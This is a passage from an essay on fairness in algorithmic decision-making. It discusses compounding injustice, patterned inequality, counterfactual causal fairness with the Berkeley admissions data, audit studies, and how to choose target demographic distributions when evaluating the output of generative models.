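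Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers the SAT scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points. It could enforce statistical parity, or it could use an individual measure that treats a disadvantaged applicant with 1500 points as similar to an advantaged one with 1600. If the college instead decides that the difference comes from personal choices, it can compare raw scores, which is also an individual measure, or require calibration within groups. An advantaged applicant who loses a place to someone with a lower raw score may appeal to individual fairness, but the underlying disagreement is about whether the college was right to adjust the scores.

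Binns's pairing is helpful, but Corbett-Davies and Goel favour calibrated scores without thinking that a disparity is free of injustice. They and Hedden disagree with supporters of parity about who should respond to the injustice. Binns asks how far a decision-maker is responsible for compounding or correcting inequalities, and suggests that this question may be even more politically contentious than what caused them.

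### Compounding injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that the decision-maker does have some responsibility. The argument has four steps:

1. Injustice leaves people with lower pay, worse health or fewer skills, and accurate data records these traits.
2. If someone treats an injustice, or a trait that directly results from it, as a reason for a decision that makes the victim worse off, that person compounds the injustice.
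3. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
4. Other reasons can outweigh this one.

In Hellman's clearest case, an insurer charges Amy more for life insurance because she is a victim of domestic abuse and therefore more likely to die. The price accurately reflects her risk, but the insurer uses the abuse itself as its reason, and Amy suffers financially as well as physically. An employer who rejects Aliyah for her poor skills is less directly involved, because it does not consider the unjust school funding that caused them. Hellman thinks the employer still bears some responsibility, because it chose its hiring criteria and cannot ignore why some applicants fail to meet them.

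A third case shows why machine learning may not help. Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him for being Black, and he wants a loan to buy a house. His lender knows that judging people by income excludes many Black applicants, so it uses machine learning to find other predictors, such as credit history, health and marital status. But the stress of discrimination damages people's health, and men with low salaries are less likely to be married. Using these predictors may therefore compound the same injustice.

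The view that the effects of past injustice should not be passed on is older than big data. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, takes it from a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs.

Step 3 rests largely on an intuition that Hellman hopes readers will share. The reason not to pass on the effects of past injustice also varies in strength. Hellman thinks it is strong enough that insurers should not charge abuse victims more, but it does not oblige somebody to stay with a violent partner, even if the partner is violent because of past abuse. In hiring and lending, it may make a difference only for people who fall just short of the usual standard.

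In the bank example, suppose that B would have had 400 high earners, like A, if employers had treated its members fairly. Discrimination has then kept 200 of B's 400 low earners from earning well. The bank refuses them because of their low incomes, so it compounds the injustice against any of them who would have been better off with a loan. But each has a 20% chance of repaying, far below the 50% the bank requires. On Hellman's account, the bank can probably refuse them, although it might have to lend to a victim of discrimination with a 49% chance of repaying.

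### Patterned inequality

In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) objects to the same kind of decision because of its effects on society. Eidelson argues that inequality does extra harm when it follows a visible trait such as race. Employers who notice that the trait predicts skills start to judge applicants by it. People who expect employers to reject them then have less reason to acquire the skills, which makes the trait a better predictor. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the losses, and stigma makes the rest of society less sympathetic. Selecting the people who are likely to do best reproduces this pattern, because disadvantage makes people less likely to do well.

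The objection would apply even if predictions were perfect. A bank that knew exactly who would repay would still lend to 360 members of A and only 240 members of B. According to Eidelson, real predictions make the pattern worse because disadvantaged people who would succeed are harder to identify, a problem Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". In the lending example, group B contains 40% of the applicants who would repay but gets only a third of the loans.

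Hellman's principle concerns wrongs to individuals, so it depends on how a person came to be worse off. Eidelson's objection depends on the present pattern and its consequences, and would be just as strong if the pattern had come about innocently. The two arguments can therefore favor lending to different people. If a low earner in A went to an unjustly underfunded school, Hellman's principle gives the bank a reason to take that into account, but a loan to that person would not change the pattern. A high earner in B whom nobody has wronged has no special claim under Hellman's principle, but lending to such people may help to change the pattern. If B's members earn less only because they are younger, neither argument has much force, since nobody has wronged them and the difference will shrink as they age.

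Eidelson's argument doesn't always favour lending more. Suppose a bank relaxes its mortgage criteria, and many of the new Black borrowers default and lose their homes. If this makes the pattern worse overall, Eidelson would prefer the original criteria, despite the greater racial disparity in loans. In the lending example, most of B's low earners would default, so there is little reason to lend to them at random.

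### The cost to the lender

Hellman distinguishes the duty not to compound an injustice from a duty to compensate its victims. A lender might object that it did not set anyone's wages and should not have to make up for the employers who did. Hellman accepts that the lender is not responsible for the original injustice, but the lender still decides how to treat a victim who applies for a loan, and it bears some responsibility if its decision makes things worse.

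Competition is a harder problem, because an insurer that stops charging abuse victims more has to recover the money from its other customers, who can then move to a cheaper company. Hellman's solution is a law that binds all insurers, and many US states have passed one. Even under such a law, someone has to cover the cost. If banks covered riskier loans to B by charging all borrowers more interest, some of the money would come from B's high earners, whose employers may have underpaid them too. Taxes, which Hedden prefers, have an advantage here because a government can choose who pays.

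### Knowing the causal history

The bank can see applicants' incomes but not what caused them. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that a good reason to suspect injustice is enough. The less likely an action is to compound an injustice, the weaker the reason against it. In the lending example, the bank can't tell which of B's 400 low earners would have earned well without discrimination, so for each of them the chance is one in two. That figure rests on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have had the same incomes, which is a version of "we're all equal".

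Hellman also considers whether people should avoid compounding misfortune as well as injustice, but leaves the question open. A parole board might hesitate to hold it against a young man that he grew up in a family of criminals, even if nobody wronged him. If misfortune counted, the bank would need to know less about the past, but most low earners in A would also have a claim, so the argument would give less support to special treatment for B.

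Eidelson's argument avoids the problem because it does not depend on history. But a bank that wanted to follow it would have to predict how its loans would affect stereotypes, wealth and segregation, which may be no easier than finding out why people's incomes are low.

### Whether parity helps the people who were wronged

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects that comparing group averages ignores who gains and loses within each group, while justice is concerned with individuals. The objection is strong in the lending example. To reach parity, the bank lends to 100 of B's low earners. If it picks them at random, about 50 will be people whom discrimination kept from earning well. Only about ten of those 50 will repay, and the other 40 or so will default.

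The bank could also reach parity by lending to only 200 of A's high earners and changing nothing for B. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes people equal by making some worse off and nobody better off. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that anyone who thinks indirect discrimination is unjust in itself has to accept strict egalitarianism, which seems open to the objection that it favours levelling down. Hellman's principle gives the bank no reason to level down, since refusing loans to members of A does not help anyone whom employers wronged. Levelling down would change the pattern that Eidelson wants to change, but Eidelson also takes into account the overall misery a policy causes.

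Neither argument therefore gives much support to parity when the people it would add are very likely to default. The case for parity is stronger when applicants can learn to do a job well, or when they fall just below a cutoff. Binns suggests that anyone who adopts parity because the data reflects unjust structures should also ask how to change those structures. In the lending example, that would mean stopping employers from underpaying members of B.

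### Equality of opportunity and relational equality

Early papers on fair machine learning referred to political philosophers only briefly. Computer scientists have since used philosophers' theories more directly, especially theories of equality of opportunity. In 2019, Hoda Heidari and colleagues reinterpreted several statistical measures of fairness as forms of equality of opportunity. They divided people's features into circumstances, for which people are not responsible, and effort, for which they are.

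Circumstances also affect how much people achieve with the same effort. The economist John Roemer proposed measuring effort by comparing people with others in the same circumstances, so that the top tenth of a disadvantaged group count as having tried as hard as the top tenth of an advantaged one. If a college treats group membership as the only circumstance and admits everyone above a certain rank within their own group, it will admit the same share of each group, which is statistical parity. This method assumes that the groups try equally hard overall. Friedler and colleagues also take from Roemer the idea that people disagree about when society should stop compensating for unequal circumstances. A college might make allowances for the effects of a bad school on an 18-year-old, while an employer might not do the same for a 40-year-old.

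Binns notes that some philosophers reject the division between luck and choice. It seems wrong, for example, that someone who freely gives up a well-paid career to help others should end up much worse off. One of these critics, Elizabeth Anderson, argued in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that egalitarians should aim for a society in which people relate to one another as equals, instead of compensating them for bad luck. On this view, which philosophers call relational equality, a single mother who chose to raise her children alone and struggles to repay a loan may still have a complaint if lending rules leave women financially dependent on men.

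Eidelson's argument is partly relational, since one harm of patterned inequality is that people become less likely to treat each other as equals. Binns raises a related question about power, asking whether an organization should make important decisions with a model at all, even if its assumptions about discrimination are right. For the bank, the answer might depend on whether members of B have any say in its criteria and whether they can borrow elsewhere if it refuses them. The 1,200 records contain no information about either.

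## The view that group membership should have caused no difference

In 2020 the US Supreme Court said that a common legal test of discrimination directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, 2025). Some researchers judge algorithms by a similar test, comparing the decision a person received with the one the same person would have received as a member of another group. Like Hellman's duty not to compound injustice, this comparison depends on how people came to have the features in their records, so anyone who makes it has to state their causal assumptions.

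### Causal graphs and counterfactual fairness

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. If employers discriminate against members of B, the graph for the lending example has an arrow from group to income and another from income to repayment. If B's members earn less only because more of them are young, the graph has no arrow from group to income, and no one in B would have earned more by belonging to A instead.

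*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes the usual way to divide a difference between groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. A direct effect runs straight from group membership to the decision, and an indirect effect runs through something else, such as income. A spurious effect is a difference that group membership did not cause. If age explains B's incomes, the whole gap in loans is spurious, and the bank has treated B fairly by the causal standard.

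Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, expressed the standard as a formula. They assume that each feature depends on its causes in the graph and on background factors, *U*, that the records leave out, such as talent or caution. To find out what would have happened to someone, an analyst first uses the person's records to estimate *U*, then changes the person's group, and finally recalculates everything that the group affects. If *X* stands for the recorded features and *Ŷ* for the prediction, a model is counterfactually fair when, for every prediction *y* and every other group *g′*:

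P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←*g*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←*g′*</sub>(*U*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *g*)

The left side describes the prediction for the person as they are, and the right side describes what it would be for the same person, with the same background factors, if they had been a member of *g′*.

A model is counterfactually fair if it uses only things that group membership does not affect. Deleting the protected attribute may not be enough. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that knows aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them. If it also knows each driver's race, it can allow for the difference in taste, and in a simple linear version of the example its prices become counterfactually fair.

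### Berkeley admissions and path-specific fairness

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44.2% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 34.6% of the 4,321 women. *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (refsmmat, 2016) reports that nobody sued, contrary to what textbooks often say, but that the university was worried enough to ask the statistician Peter Bickel to look at the figures. Bickel and two colleagues found that the gap largely disappeared when they compared men and women within each department. The table, from the University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, covers the six largest departments.

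| Department | Share of male applicants admitted | Share of female applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

At Berkeley, women mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. In the usual causal graph, sex affects the choice of department, which affects admission, and sex may also affect admission directly. Kusner and colleagues' basic definition forbids both routes. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* that in this case the definition requires men and women to have equal overall admission rates. Berkeley's rates were unequal, so its admissions do not meet the definition.

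Path-specific versions of this view forbid only some of the routes by which group membership can affect a decision. Kusner and colleagues suggest that the route through department is acceptable if applicants controlled their choice. Then only the direct arrow matters, and Berkeley's admissions look fair, or even slightly favorable to women. But someone may consider the route through department unfair too, either because they think schools and families steered women away from engineering or because they object that universities spent less on the subjects women chose. People on both sides can accept every number in the table, and more applications of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

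Mediation analysis measures how much of a gap runs along each route. To estimate the direct effect at Berkeley, an analyst keeps the women's choices of department and compares the women's admission rates with the men's:

direct effect = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> [P(admitted | *d*, women) − P(admitted | *d*, men)] × P(*d* | women)

The sum runs over the departments, *d*. For the six in the table, it is almost exactly zero, because 30.3% of the women got in and 30.3% would have done so at the men's rates. With the men's choices, the result is different. About 44.5% of the men got in, but 51.5% would have at the women's rates, mainly because so many men applied to department A. Bhadane and colleagues also warn that the average can be zero even when some departments favour men and others favour women. This is partly why the women's result is near zero, since their advantage in department A offsets small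 disadvantages in C and E.

### Lending as if wages had been fair

Suppose again that discrimination moved 200 members of B from high to low incomes, and that the bank somehow knows which 200. They would have been high earners as members of A, so a counterfactually fair bank has to treat them as such and lend to them. At fair wages 160 of them would have repaid, but at their actual wages only 40 will. A score of 0.8 would be accurate for these people in a world without wage discrimination, but the bank's losses depend on their actual repayment rate, which is 0.2.

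Kusner and colleagues would fit the scores to actual repayments, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Of the 800 people across the two groups who would have earned well, 520 repay, so all 800 get a score of 0.65. That score is too low for those in A, 80% of whom repay, and too high for those in B, 50% of whom do.

In reality, the bank can't tell which of B's 400 low earners were held back by employers, so Kusner and colleagues' method averages over the possibilities. Each of the 400 is equally likely to belong with the people who score 0.65 or with those who score 0.2, so each scores 0.425. With a cutoff of 0.5, the bank refuses them all and lends to the same 600 high earners as before.

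Defenders can reply that actual repayment is the wrong basis for the decision. Kusner and colleagues say that if belonging to B makes people more likely to default, this may be because the world "punishes individuals in a way that is out of their control". They accept that it may sound unfair to make banks lend at rates that do not match borrowers' chances of success. But they argue that lending fairly to female business owners, for example, could increase the number of successful women's businesses, which could weaken the prejudice that holds such businesses back.

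This is plausible for a business loan, which can raise the borrower's income, but much less so for a loan that most of the borrowers can't repay from their wages. A defender of the causal view could instead adopt a path-specific standard that allows group membership to affect decisions through income, on the grounds that income affects whether people can repay. The bank's original model would then pass, because it uses only income.

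### Testing real decisions

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, applied mediation analysis to 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. After adjustment for neighbourhood characteristics, the gap was 7.9 percentage points. Rajamanickam attributes 1.9 points to a direct effect of race and 6.1 to applicants' finances, including 2.4 to their debts relative to income and 1.6 to their credit scores. The lenders therefore have to justify only the 1.9 points if it is acceptable for race to affect denials through applicants' finances, and the full 7.9 if it is not.

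Rajamanickam's claim that the 1.9 points are a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination is too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 3.6. The data did not include credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from approved applicants' interest rates and from lenders' stated reasons for denying the others. The scores, a supposed cause of the lending decision, are therefore partly derived from that decision. Lenders may also have considered factors missing from the data, such as savings, and if the effect of these factors differs by race, it could look like a direct effect of race.

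Matched-pair audits avoid the problem of missing information because the researchers write the applications themselves. They send out applications that are alike except for a randomly assigned sign of group membership, then compare the responses. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan put stereotypically Black or white names on otherwise similar résumés and found that the names affected how often employers called back. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) cites a count of more than ninety such experiments between 2005 and 2016. Researchers now test language models with matched résumés too, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs.

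The main difficulty is that a name can also suggest someone's age, religion or nationality. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth records and a survey, and dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are disproportionately given to Black people but were not recognised as Black names. Audits also test only the direct route. If an auditor sent the bank pairs of applicants with equal incomes, one from A and one from B, the bank would treat them identically, and the auditor would find nothing wrong, whatever had caused B's low incomes.

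### Removing the effect of group membership

A developer who finds a forbidden route can drop the features along it or adjust them. Kusner and colleagues tried adjustment on a survey of 21,790 American law students, using entrance test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades. They assumed that race and sex affected all three, so they could not use any recorded feature unadjusted. Instead, they predicted each student's test score and college grades from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the differences. Each student's results were therefore measured against the average for students of the same race and sex.

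The typical error in predicted grades was 0.873 for a model that used all the information, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, and 0.918 for the adjusted model. Another version, which estimated each student's underlying "knowledge", had an error of 0.929. The loss of accuracy is modest but hard to interpret, because Kusner and colleagues consider the first-year grades biased as well.

Subtracting group averages leaves every group with the same average, so the result is close to statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes this link in its title. The causal standard is stricter in one way. It rules out reaching parity by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, because a strong candidate's chances would then depend on their group. The subtraction also assumes that the groups would have had equal scores if race and sex had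 made no difference, which is a causal version of the "we're all equal" assumption.

### Whether sex and race can be separate causes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object that the Berkeley graph misrepresents what sex is. To separate the direct effect of sex from the effect of department, an analyst has to assume modularity: that one arrow can change while the rest of the graph stays the same. They compare the graph to one with arrows from "Catholic" to believing in papal infallibility and going to Sunday Mass, which are part of what Catholicism is. If all Catholics gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, being Catholic would mean something else, and an analyst couldn't assume that it would still have its other effects.

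Similarly, they argue, being associated with mathematics is part of what it means to be a man in our society. An analyst who imagines women applying to mathematics departments as often as men has changed what sex means as well as where women apply. Such patterns also make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but would not commit that kind of wrong, because earlobes have no social significance. If the analyst removes everything that gives sex its significance, the "direct effect" that remains is no longer what people were worried about.

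Kusner and colleagues had already considered a simpler objection, that nobody can change a person's race. They treat "changing a person's race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, some of which are possible, such as changing the name on a job application. In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), the philosopher Naftali Weinberger develops this idea into the reply that audits change a signal of race without changing race itself.

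Weinberger borrows an example from Kohler-Hausmann's article *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied the effects of capes would misunderstand the society, because people are deferring to rank. Weinberger agrees, but says that giving a commoner a cape and stick would still be a good way to test whether people treat Royals differently. Similarly, a researcher can't turn a forged painting into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer.

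The method works only if researchers can change the signal by itself. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a version in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than the real one. People may react differently to the same smile on a man, so this does not necessarily mean that Clinton's sex had not hurt her. A fairer test might change the smiles too, but then it is hard to decide what else to change. Weinberger concedes that in such cases the question has no clear causal meaning.

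The reply succeeds for résumé audits, where the employer sees only a few pages. It works less well for counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because that requires working out how someone's schooling and wages would have differed after a life in another group. Weinberger thinks a rejected job applicant is presumably not asking about that. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody has to choose which imaginary world to compare with. The bank could choose one in which employers had paid B's members fairly. It is easier to make sense of employers behaving differently than of the same people having a different race.

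The two sides have since moved closer. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, a later paper that continues the objection, accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they defend a theory of what race is and what fair treatment requires. Weinberger also thinks it takes a moral judgment to decide that an employer may consider qualifications affected by past discrimination.

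### Where the causal graph comes from

Representative data cannot determine the graph. Kusner and colleagues note that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even with experiments on every variable. Recording applicants' ages would help the bank choose between the two explanations of B's incomes, but some other, unrecorded cause could still be affecting them.

The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem about Berkeley admissions in the 1970s. Comparing men and women within departments can mislead if an unrecorded factor, such as the state they live in, affects both which department they apply to and whether they get in. For instance, if the women who applied to a department were better prepared than the men, equal admission rates would conceal discrimination.

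Bhadane and colleagues therefore looked for a test that allows for any hidden cause of this kind. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department *d*:

max<sub>*s*</sub> P(*d*, admitted | *s*) + max<sub>*s*</sub> P(*d*, rejected | *s*) ≤ 1

Here *s* is the applicant's sex, and each term takes whichever sex has the larger share. Given their other assumptions, a total above 1 would be evidence of discrimination, while a total below 1 would mean only that some graph without discrimination fits the data. They applied the test to the six largest departments by drawing a million sets of probabilities consistent with the admissions figures, and none gave a total above 1. They conclude that the fairness of Berkeley's admissions is "undecidable" from this data.

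The test was almost certain to give this result. The largest total in the table is about 0.32, for department C. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the largest total would have been only 0.44, because 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied to C. A hidden cause could explain even that outcome, if everyone would have applied to a different department had they been the other sex, and if the departments' decisions happened to follow the same hidden trait. Nobody would believe this explanation, but the reasons for rejecting it come from knowledge of how applicants choose departments and how departments decide whom to admit.

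## What the output of a generative model should be compared with

All the standards considered so far apply to decisions about real people. Generative models, which write text or draw pictures in response to a request called a prompt, often have to invent people. If someone asks for a character who is "a CEO in the United States", the model may have to make the CEO a man or a woman. Neither answer is wrong, because there is no real CEO to check it against. Calibration and equalized odds compare predictions with true outcomes, so they don't apply.

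Generative models work partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different characters, and a pattern appears only over many attempts. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading language models to create a US chief executive 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between the sexes would make them 50.0% of the characters. People disagree about which of these figures the models should match, if any. Adopting one as a standard means choosing a target distribution, the mix of groups that the outputs are supposed to show.

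### From word embeddings to Gemini

Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, gave early evidence that programs trained on text pick up who does which job. In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues compared embeddings with US labour statistics and found that the names of occupations with a higher share of women tended to be closer to words for women. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) later used the same statistics to study how gender bias develops in a language model. For Britain, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between embeddings and employment figures, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

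*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that word embeddings matched people's stereotypes about occupations more closely than they matched the numbers of men and women in each occupation. The stereotype ratings came from *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), for which ten crowd-workers rated each occupation.

Image generators often exaggerated real demographic differences. *Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes audits in which generated surgeons and physicians were white men far more often than real ones are. Google tried to avoid this kind of result in Gemini, its conversational app, which gained an image generator in February 2024. According to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*, the company wanted the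 images to reflect the diversity of its users around the world. But Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini produced Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers and seemed to refuse to draw white people.

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president apologised for images that were "inaccurate or even offensive". Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes his explanation that the company's efforts to show a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The argument has continued, and the US government has since made rules on the neutrality of models that federal agencies buy.

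A model can also exaggerate some differences while reversing others. Van der Linden and colleagues had four language models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. The models mostly assigned one gender to each occupation. If 60% of the people in a job are women, a model that always gives the most likely answer will make every worker a woman, so each profile is plausible but the collection is badly distorted. For race, the white share of workers was 31 percentage points lower than in the labour statistics and the Black share 9 points lower. The Asian share was 12 points higher and the Hispanic share 17 points higher, with nearly all the housekeepers described as Hispanic.

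The researchers separated these two kinds of distortion by fitting a line relating each group's share of the profiles to its actual share of each occupation. A line that is too high or too low means the models over- or underrepresent the group in general. A slope above 1 means they exaggerate the differences between occupations. These measurements are useful for describing what the models do, but van der Linden and colleagues treat the labour statistics as a description of the world, not as an ideal.

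### The case for each comparator

The argument for matching the workforce is that a model's output should be accurate. Readers may take invented people as evidence about real ones, and companies use invented customers to design products. Suppose the bank in the lending example wants 600 imaginary borrowers to test its customer service. Its real borrowers are 400 members of A and 200 members of B, so a set with 300 from each would give it a false idea of who its borrowers are. Van der Linden and colleagues also mention "diversity washing", in which images suggest more inclusion than exists.

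If the bank wants characters for an advert inviting people to apply, matching its current borrowers seems a poor choice. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who do not see themselves in a profession are less likely to think they could enter it. The bank could instead match its applicants, who are split evenly between the two groups. Similarly, the output for the CEO prompt could match the US population, on the grounds that any resident could be imagined in the job.

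For men and women, matching the population is almost the same as giving equal shares. The two targets differ much more for small groups. If models match the population, a group that makes up 1% of a country will be missing from about three in four sets of 30 characters. Equal shares would make such groups easy to see.

Zheng and colleagues object that equal shares depend on how we draw the categories. If a survey lists Christians, Muslims, Jews and people with no religion, Christians get a quarter of the characters. If a survey of the same country lists Catholics and Protestants separately, Christians get two-fifths.

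A developer could also reject every target, since no single character is a mistake and users who care about a character's sex can specify it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that systems could sometimes offer several answers. For example, Google Translate gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify a sex. This works well for a short translation but would be tiresome for every minor character in a novel. And a developer who sets no target still releases a model with some mix of outputs, which may be as lopsided as the one Zheng and colleagues found.

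### Four commitments for justifying a target

Zheng and colleagues argue that none of these figures becomes a standard just because somebody has measured it. Before scoring a model against a distribution, an evaluator has to make and defend four commitments:

1. *What the outputs distribute, and for what use.* Zheng and colleagues are interested in people's chances of being depicted in a role, which are different from their chances of getting the job. They assume a general, present-day use, as opposed to a historical scene or a simulated workforce. They count each invented character once.
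2. *Whose representation counts.* The evaluator has to name a population, say what makes someone a member of it, and explain why its members matter for this use. Zheng and colleagues choose the residents of the place named in the prompt.
3. *How much weight each person gets.* They give every resident equal weight because they see no relevant reason to do otherwise. Each group's target is therefore its share of the population, and the target is the same for every job.
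4. *Which data and categories supply the numbers.* They use official statistics on residents where possible, and make no comparison where the data is inadequate. They could compare religion in 11 of their 12 places, but race or ethnicity in only five.

Zheng and colleagues reject workforce shares at the second step. Labour statistics may accurately measure who has a job, but that outcome depends on education, barriers to promotion, personnel practices and discrimination. An evaluator who uses the figures as a target is aiming to reproduce that outcome. This may be right for simulating a workforce, and Zheng and colleagues allow it if the evaluator declares and defends the goal. Without such a goal, they think there is no special reason to base an imaginary jobholder's appearance on current jobholders.

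This is a good argument against using workforce shares automatically, but a weaker one for using population shares. Slavery, expulsions, immigration laws and wars over borders helped determine who lives in each country, so an unjust history is not a reason to prefer population shares to workforce shares. That preference rests on the premise that all residents matter when someone asks for a CEO in their country. Zheng and colleagues openly adopt this premise and accept that other considerations could defeat it. Someone who thinks the prompt is about CEOs rather than residents can reject the premise without making a factual mistake.

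Using the same target for every role is also sometimes hard to defend. Most nursing home residents are women, largely because women live longer. A model that showed half of them as men would misrepresent nursing homes, and it is hard to see whom this would help. Zheng and colleagues allow for a target based on the people eligible for a role, but that target would need its own justification.

### How far the choice of comparator moves the scores

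To apply their argument, Zheng and colleagues built a test called AP-Bench. Six models wrote about people in six roles and 12 places, using two formats and two kinds of prompt, with 30 attempts at each combination, for a total of 51,840 texts. One kind of prompt did not mention demographic traits. The other told the model to state the character's gender, race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but let the model choose them.

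They measured the distance between the outputs and a comparator using Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* is the mix of outputs, *Q* is the comparator and *M* is the average of the two, then:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log<sub>2</sub>(*Q*/*M*)

The sums run over the groups. The result is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no group in common. A model that portrayed every US chief executive as a woman would score 0.31 when compared with equal shares of women and men, and 0.46 when compared with the actual shares among US chief executives.

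The table shows the main results, starting with the model closest to population shares. The scores combine race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and come from the prompts that told models to state these traits. The last column gives the average size of the change in a single comparison, such as the religions of a model's characters in one role and place.

| Model | Against population shares | Against equal shares | Average change in individual comparisons |
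|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Chance can't explain scores this high. Models that matched the population exactly would almost always score below about 0.033, even with samples this small.

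Replacing the comparator changed individual scores by about 0.3 on average, but some rose while others fell, so the overall scores moved by only 0.04 to 0.07. The only change in the models' ranking was that Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-Max swapped the last two places. The comparator therefore matters a great deal for judging how a model portrays a particular role in a particular country, but much less for deciding which of these models comes closest to a target overall.

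The experiment compared population shares only with equal shares. It did not test workforce shares, which Zheng and colleagues argue against most, so it can't show how much using them would change the scores. The results may also differ from those in ordinary use, where people rarely tell a model to state a character's religion and sexual orientation. Without that instruction, the researchers could compare only gender across all six models, and the scores were lower, at 0.116 to 0.291.

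Zheng and colleagues don't claim that any of these scores shows whether a model is fair. That claim would require two more premises: that unfairness consists in distance from the best-justified target, and that their own target is close enough to that one. They leave the second premise open because they have not examined every possible target.

### Letting users declare a target

Some researchers let users choose the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system that takes a prompt, such as "a full-color headshot of a doctor", and the user's declared target. The system rewrites the prompt for each group and divides the images among the groups in the declared proportions. If the target is one-third light, one-third medium and one-third dark skin, a set of 60 images includes 20 from each version of the prompt. Anyone can then check the results against the target.

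Nizam and Davis tried the system on several older image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. With the original prompts, one version gave the two darkest of six skin types to fewer than 2% of people in high-status jobs and more than 48% of people in low-status jobs. When they set a uniform target, the share in high-status jobs rose to 30%. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences between each group's actual and target shares. The average error across all the jobs fell from 0.129 to 0.030.

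Two other correction methods made the error worse. One of them, EntiGen, gave dark skin to 78% of the people in high-status jobs, when the target was a third. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions in the training data often mention dark skin but seldom mention light skin, so asking for dark skin has a much stronger effect than asking for light skin.

Nizam and Davis say they do not know the correct target and want only to make the choice visible. But their system needs a default, so it uses a language model to look up real proportions for an occupation. For "a person suspected of a crime", it uses equal shares of each skin type instead, because Nizam and Davis think arrest records reflect policing patterns and would be an inappropriate target. That seems right, but Zheng and colleagues make much the same objection to employment figures. Most users will probably accept whatever the default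 is, so the people who set it still have to defend it. Letting users choose also allows some to exclude a group on purpose, a risk Nizam and Davis acknowledge.

### Recognition instead of distribution

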